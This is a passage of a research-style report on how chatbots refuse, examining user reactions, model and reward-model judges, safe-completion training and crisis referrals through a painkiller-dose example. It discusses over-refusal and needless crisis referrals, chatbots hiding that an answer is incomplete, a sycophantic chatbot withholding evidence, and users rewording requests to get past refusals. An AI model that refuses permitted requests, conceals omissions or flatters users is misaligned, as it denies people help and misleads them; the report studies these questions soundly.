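Users who continued after a refusal were not necessarily satisfied. In the riskier sample, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a GPT-3.5 refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev's method also assumes that nothing else about near-identical prompts affects both the refusal and what the user does next. In addition, many users in these logs were enthusiasts or testers. The results are still better evidence than votes of a negative effect on behaviour, because these users were deciding whether to continue their own conversations.

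### Models as judges of refusals

Developers often use one model to judge another's replies because collecting human votes is slow and expensive. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), a follow-up to the Arena study, compared users' votes with the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same pairs of replies. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama.

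That difference arises partly because the models gave far fewer ties, which also raised the win rates of normal replies. The table excludes ties and shows how often each type of reply won the remaining comparisons.

| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Users and models still disagree about ethical refusals, much more than they do about technical ones. Users preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, while both models ranked ethical refusals higher. Pasch's explanation is that developers train models to be cautious, and this training leads the models to favor cautious responses when judging.

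This does not make the models wrong, because some Arena users were testing whether a chatbot would break its rules, and a judge that rewarded whatever those users liked would train the chatbot to comply. But a developer who relies on model judges could make a chatbot refuse more often and see little sign in its scores that users minded. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models, and newer judges may rate responses differently.

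Reward models raise a similar problem earlier, during training. Zheng and colleagues had five of them, plus GPT-4o as a judge, score the five reply strategies from their experiment. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals, although participants had liked it best. Several models scored a flat refusal highest, but only when the prompt stated a malicious motive.

Giving a flat refusal the top score in that situation is defensible, even though participants assigned a malicious motive preferred full answers. The low scores for partial compliance are harder to interpret. A reward model might mark down a vague answer because it is less useful than a full one or because it hides that something is missing, and the scores do not show which reason applies.

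The reward models' scores also differed. On a second set of requests that appeared harmful, two of the models scored full compliance highest whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers with the same written rules could therefore end up with chatbots that refuse quite differently if they used different reward models.

### Tests that penalise guessing

When a chatbot does not know a fact, it can say so or guess. Benchmarks that count only correct answers favour guessing, since a guess might be right. The factual test by Deniz and colleagues instead accepts "I don't know" and penalises only false answers, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by never answering. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which the Llama model with the fewest false answers among the questions it attempted also refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

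Users might well prefer a model that guesses. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants who saw two unexplained refusals gave them an average satisfaction rating of 1.23 out of 5, and gave false answers 2.98. If those ratings carried over, a model that guessed on 60% of the questions it could not answer and declined the rest would average about 2.3 on those questions. A model that guessed on only 5% would average 1.3. Based on the ratings from the group that saw two explained refusals, explaining every refusal would narrow the gap between the two models from about 1.0 point to 0.6.

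These averages cover only the questions a model gets wrong or declines, and a more knowledgeable model would have fewer of those. The experiment also measured satisfaction before anyone had acted on an answer, and it did not follow participants after that. A person who learned that a chatbot had invented a confident reply about a drug interaction might trust it much less than someone it had told that it did not know.

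### What a single message cannot show

An earlier message can change whether a chatbot answers the next one. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions calling for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either at the start of a conversation or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. All nine answered the opinion questions less often when the factual question came first, with drops of 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's answer rate fell from 29.3% to 10.8%.

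The drop did not appear when Jordan used requests from public benchmarks, so it does not happen in every conversation. Still, it shows that for some questions a single-message score fails to predict even the second reply, and people who discuss grief or illness with a chatbot may exchange hundreds of messages.

Chatbots can also do worse in longer conversations. In *GlobeBench*, models scored 26.7 points lower on items longer than 40 turns than on shorter items testing the same skill. A chatbot that does well on isolated medical questions might still lose track of a symptom the user mentioned an hour earlier, and the user could take this for indifference.

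Some users' reactions to a refusal depend on their history with the chatbot. U2, for example, had come to see the chatbot as a friend and was angry when it refused. A benchmark item doesn't include that history, so testers who scored the reply to U2's message by itself might reasonably mark the refusal as correct.

Longer tests are harder to build because what the user says next depends on what the chatbot just said. Nepal and colleagues gave their simulated user a fixed script, Pasch excluded longer conversations, and Kireyev looked only at whether the user replied to the chatbot's first message.

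### Whether scores predict trust

To find out whether models with higher benchmark scores are trusted more, researchers would have to measure both trust and scores for the same models. The main studies of refusals did not do this. Pasch counted votes, Zheng and colleagues collected reactions to single replies, and Kireyev recorded whether people kept writing. Nahar and colleagues did ask whether a system seemed trustworthy, but all their groups saw replies from the same two models, so benchmark scores could not have explained any difference in trust between the groups.

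The claim that trust diverges from benchmark scores is therefore an inference from evidence that the scores leave out much of a chatbot's conduct and that people react to that conduct. This evidence does not rule out that people trust higher-scoring models more.

Benchmark scores could predict performance trust quite well. Among the Edinburgh students, perceived expertise had the strongest link with overall trust, and a model that does better on capability tests will probably seem more expert. Newer models may also improve in several ways at once. If one knows more and refuses fewer harmless requests, its scores and its users' trust could rise together, and researchers would struggle to tell which improvement had raised trust.

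Comparing many models would not easily settle whether benchmark scores are related to user trust, because the sample size is the number of models, however many people rate each one. With 12 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

An experiment with a single model would be more practical. Researchers could create two versions, one that refuses courteously and one that accuses the user when it refuses, and confirm that both get the same scores on capability, safety and over-refusal tests. They could then randomly assign people to use one version for several weeks. If moral trust fell only among people using the accusing version, that would show directly that versions with equal scores can affect trust differently.

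## Ways of setting limits, and what each one costs

A developer that wants a chatbot to withhold something still has to choose how. Suppose someone types "How much of this painkiller is too much?" and gives no reason. The chatbot receives the same words whether the person is checking before taking another tablet, a child has just swallowed several, or the person is thinking about suicide or poisoning somebody.

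The table gives six possible replies, with invented wording, and their likely effects on three kinds of user. The effects are a matter of judgement, because no study appears to have tested all six replies on all three groups.

| Reply | Invented wording | User with an ordinary reason | User at risk of suicide | User who means to harm someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." | Learns nothing, even in an emergency | May feel rejected and gets no route to help | Gets nothing |
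| Explained refusal | "I don't give amounts, because a wrong figure could hurt someone." | Knows why, but still has no answer | May feel less blamed, but gets no route to help | Gets nothing, but learns which rule to get around |
| Partial compliance | "It depends on the medicine and the person, so it's best to be careful." | May think this is all there is to know | Gets no clear warning and no route to help | Gets nothing usable and may not notice |
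| Safe completion with its limit stated | "An overdose can be dangerous even if the person feels well. If someone has taken too much, call emergency services or a poison centre now. I won't give amounts, but a pharmacist can." | Gets the urgent advice and knows what is missing | Gets a route to emergency help, but nobody to talk to | Gets a general warning and learns what the chatbot withholds |
| Clarifying question | "Has someone already taken too much, or are you checking first?" | Gets a more fitting answer, one message later | Has an opening to say what is wrong, but may leave | Can lie |
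| Help with a referral | The limit stated on the packet, with numbers for a poison centre and a crisis line | Gets an answer, but may find the crisis line out of place | Gets a route to help, along with a figure they could misuse | Gets a figure that is also on the packet |

A chatbot can combine these, for instance by giving the urgent advice and then asking the question. The flat refusal does little for the first two groups, and it protects a possible victim only if the person asking can't find the answer elsewhere. The dose limit for an ordinary painkiller is printed on the packet, but instructions for making a poison are harder to find, so refusing to give them prevents more harm. A rule that suits one of these requests may therefore not suit the other.

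Most people who ask about painkillers probably don't intend to harm themselves or anyone else. Varadarajan and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If those users were 20 times as likely as everyone else to ask about overdoses, they would make up only about 3% of the people asking. One death outweighs a great deal of annoyance, so that low share alone doesn't justify answering everyone. But refusing isn't necessarily safer, because some of the other 97% may be dealing with an accidental overdose and need advice within minutes.

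### What developers' rules and California law require

OpenAI used to train its models to judge the request, answering in full if it seemed harmless and refusing otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company moved away from this. Its o3 model fully answered one question about setting off fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information, apparently because the second sounded more like a plan. People with bad intentions can exploit this by rewording a request, and honest users are refused when they word one badly.

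Safe-completion training bases limits on whether the reply is safe, rather than on the request. The model first learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers directly when a request is harmless, and gives general guidance without usable detail when the subject is restricted. When it cannot safely fulfil any part of the request, it refuses courteously, with a brief reason and alternatives.

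In the next stage of training, the reward for each reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both from 0 to 1. The table shows this calculation for the painkiller question, using invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Vague answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Urgent advice with the limit stated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
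| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Detailed answer with a severe violation | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a severe violation. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but still scores very low overall, so the formula favors responses that say something useful. The model can also score for helpfulness indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a relevant alternative. However, a response with a minor violation can still be rewarded, and in this example it scores slightly higher than a vague answer.

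Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. In one comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe on the others, and more helpful. A language model assigned the scores and counted helpfulness only for replies it had judged safe. Human reviewers also assessed replies, but the researchers did not ask the people who had sent the prompts whether they felt helped or trusted the chatbot. The subjects named in the paper are crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, so the results may not carry over to medical questions.

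Yuan and colleagues describe a policy under which a model should politely refuse anyone who expresses a clear intention to do harm, even if it could give the same general information to somebody else. Other researchers want to keep refusals but improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards explaining its refusal and offering something constructive.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, from October 2026, leaves much to the model's judgement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz reports that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. For the painkiller question,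 that favours a reply that would serve both a parent whose child has swallowed tablets and someone in despair.

OpenAI has also promised ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". A flat refusal would seem to break that promise if someone has already taken too much of the painkiller. The promise comes from the 2025 edition, in a section that Mowshowitz found unchanged in the new one. The painkiller question is a difficult case, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult ones.

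Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and less on rules than OpenAI's document, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened. Askell and colleagues treat unhelpfulness as a drawback in its own right, and they worry about a model that recommends professional help mainly to protect itself. Both ideas are reasons against refusing flatly or giving only a referral, but they don't determine how much detail Claude should give a stranger who asks about painkillers.

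California law is more specific about crisis referrals. Since January 2026, according to Nepal and colleagues, companion chatbots have had to give them to users who express suicidal thoughts. The user asking about painkillers expresses none, so the duty would probably not apply, and the company would have to decide whether to add a crisis line. A company worried about liability might add one whenever a user mentions pills. Nepal and colleagues cite recent arguments that safety training can already make chatbots less helpful by causing them to add crisis resources where they don't belong.

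Current laws also don't specify what a chatbot should do when someone declines the referral. This is likely to happen often. Nepal and colleagues note that people with worse symptoms are usually more reluctant to seek help, a pattern researchers call help negation. A company may therefore meet its legal duty by displaying a number that the people in most danger are least likely to call.

### Whether a chatbot should say that it is holding back

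Partial compliance and a safe completion can contain exactly the same information, but they differ in whether the chatbot tells the user that something is missing. Yuan and colleagues define a safe completion as general guidance within the safety rules, and they don't require the model to admit that it has left anything out. A model could therefore learn to give vague answers without saying that they are incomplete. Tang and colleagues count a safe completion that redirects the conversation as a refusal, because it does not give users the engagement they expected.

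There are reasons for a chatbot to leave information out without saying so. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated vague partial answers well above open refusals. A sentence such as "I won't give amounts" can make an innocent person feel suspected, and it shows someone with bad intentions what to reword. Doctors and librarians also routinely leave things out without announcing it.

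But a doctor usually leaves out what the patient doesn't need, while a chatbot that withholds the figure leaves out what the user asked for. An omission becomes deceptive when the user thinks the answer is complete and would act differently if they knew it wasn't. Someone who is told only to be careful with painkillers may conclude that there is no firm limit, or that the chatbot doesn't know it. If the chatbot says that it won't give amounts but a pharmacist can, that person knows whom to ask.

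Concealment also damages trust more once users discover it. Suppose a chatbot holds something back in 5 answers out of 100. If it admits this each time, the user knows which five to check elsewhere. If it doesn't, and the user later finds out, the user can't tell which of the 100 are incomplete. U1 had this problem with the soft refusals she called camouflage.

Users with bad intentions seem to gain little from being told that a chatbot is withholding something. Someone planning to poison a relative already knows that the amount matters, so learning that the chatbot won't supply it doesn't help them. On some technical subjects, the exact point where an answer stops could reveal which step is dangerous. A chatbot can avoid this by describing its limit in general terms, without showing where it left something out.

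OpenAI's new rules also seem to favour openness. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out part of an answer without telling the user.

Admitting limits may lower trust. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that ignorance can sustain trust, and that openness about a system's limitations and error rates may weaken the "illusion of competence" on which some of that trust depends. It is a position paper with no new data. The people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed rated honesty about limits as the most important quality in a chatbot, though they might still trust one less after it admitted a limit. Even if Gulati and Oliver are right, the trust lost would be trust in an answer that the user had wrongly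 thought complete.

Zheng and colleagues tested partial answers, but none that admitted leaving something out. A simple experiment to test the effect of that admission is still missing. Researchers could give two groups the same partial answer, with a sentence admitting the omission in one group's version. They could then show both groups what the chatbot left out and ask whether they would consult it again.

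Tang and colleagues recommend telling users about limits before they run into one. Someone who knows that a chatbot doesn't give medicine doses is less likely to take a later refusal as a judgement of them. Users probably wouldn't read a long list of limits on the first screen, so the notice might work better when a conversation first turns to a restricted subject.

Chatbots do not consistently admit even basic limits. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, they acknowledged their limitations compared with human help in an average of 35.5% of replies while the simulated user was declining referrals. In four of the five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer version did so less often.

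### How far users' preferences should decide

Developers have good reasons to listen to users. Only users can report that a reply felt like an accusation, and a company that overrules people for their own good risks treating them as children. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked but should leave the decision to them.

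Users' ratings are a poor guide to what a chatbot should withhold, because the people an answer would harm don't rate it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants playing someone with a malicious motive still preferred full answers, and had no reason to prefer anything else.

The preferences of people at risk are harder to interpret. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people at higher risk were less enthusiastic about a handover. Their reluctance to accept help may be part of the crisis, and if so, a chatbot should keep encouraging them to accept it. But they may also know from experience that handovers go badly. In that case, the chatbot should suggest another contact, or the crisis service should change. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by surveying preferences. They would have to follow what happens to people after a handover.

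Tang and colleagues point out that professionals are held to a duty of care, so their judgement is not a neutral standard either. A clinician who recommends a crisis line has met a professional obligation whether or not the call goes well.

Measuring trust instead of preference would not solve the problem, because people can trust a chatbot for bad reasons. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot had four versions, all with access to the same information. Two presented both sides throughout. The other two began with both sides but argued only for the participant's view once they had learned it. In each pair, one version also praised the participant, while the other kept a neutral tone.

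Participants then rated how artificial and insincere the chatbot's messages seemed, and whether it was putting on an act to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to measure how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Agreed with the participant | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

According to Sun and Wang, a chatbot's agreement lowered people's trust when it came with flattery, because the flattery made them suspicious. When the chatbot kept a neutral tone, agreement raised trust because people found it more authentic than being given both sides, even though the agreeable version was the one instructed to please them.

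Users also felt less irritation and resistance when the chatbot agreed with them than when it gave a balanced account. This reduction was associated with a gain of about 0.25 points, on a seven-point scale, in how reliable, informed and expert the chatbot seemed. But the chatbot that agreed withheld half of the evidence it had, so it deserved less trust as a source on self-driving cars.

The effects were small. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's tone and opinions but could only measure how authentic it seemed, so something else may explain why authenticity and trust rose together. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the flattering versions 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81. They also had little at stake in a short chat about cars. Still, the experiment is a concrete case of trust increasing because a chatbot left something out.

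A vague answer about painkillers could benefit in the same way, because it is smooth and polite and contains nothing to object to. If developers chose replies by how much users trusted them, they might pick the one that best hid its limit.

User preferences are a safer guide when the chatbot withholds the same information in every version of a reply and tells the user it is doing so. The versions then differ only in tone, length and explanation, and the user is the best judge of those. Deciding what to withhold requires other evidence, such as how easily people can find the information elsewhere and what they do with it.

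### Whether to ask why someone wants to know

A clarifying question could distinguish a worried parent from a person in despair. Tang and colleagues recommend that chatbots work with users in stages to clarify what they intend. The suicide-prevention training that Nepal and colleagues describe also begins by asking directly about suicide.

Some people will lie. If 90% of ordinary users say that they are checking a dose, and 90% of would-be poisoners say the same, the chatbot can't use that answer to tell them apart. People at risk have less reason to lie, and some may want to be asked. Suppose that 3% of those who ask about painkillers are at risk, as in the earlier calculation, and that half of them would say so. By asking 1,000 people, the chatbot would identify 15 who needed a different kind of help, but it would also have to question 985 others.

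Whether people answer truthfully also depends on how the chatbot responds to honest answers. OpenAI's policy of refusing anyone who states a harmful intention is reasonable for a user who threatens to blow up a building. But if a chatbot treated a user who admitted to suicidal thoughts the same way, that user would get less help than someone who lied, and would have a reason to lie next time. The chatbot should offer more help after such an admission, even if it also becomes more careful about what it reveals.

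Honest users also object that being asked why they want information is intrusive. Nobody has to give a reason before reading a medicine leaflet. A truthful answer might reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a violent partner to a company that may keep a record of the conversation.

Some questions avoid most of these problems because users gain nothing by lying. The answer to "Has someone already taken too much?" changes which help the chatbot offers, but someone who falsely says yes gets only advice to call a poison centre. Asking "Are you a nurse?" gives users a reason to lie if a yes gets them the figure that the chatbot was withholding. The chatbot can also give the urgent advice before it asks anything, so that nobody has to disclose a secret to get it or wait for another message in an emergency.

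Training for safe completion makes such questions less necessary, because the reply should be safe whoever reads it. But it gives less detail to people with a good reason to want more, such as someone managing several prescriptions for an elderly parent, because they can't prove their reason in a chat. A hospital that provides a chatbot to its own nurses can allow fuller answers because it knows who they are, but a carer at home has no such employer to vouch for them.

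A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask. Mowshowitz summarises part of the new Model Spec's guidance on past chats and memories as advice to work such information in "silently or naturally" where possible. This spares people an awkward question, but it can hide a limit from them. Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that her brother has died, and asks about painkillers in June. If the chatbot gives her a less detailed answer because of the death and doesn't say so, she has no chance to explain that the tablets are for a bad back.
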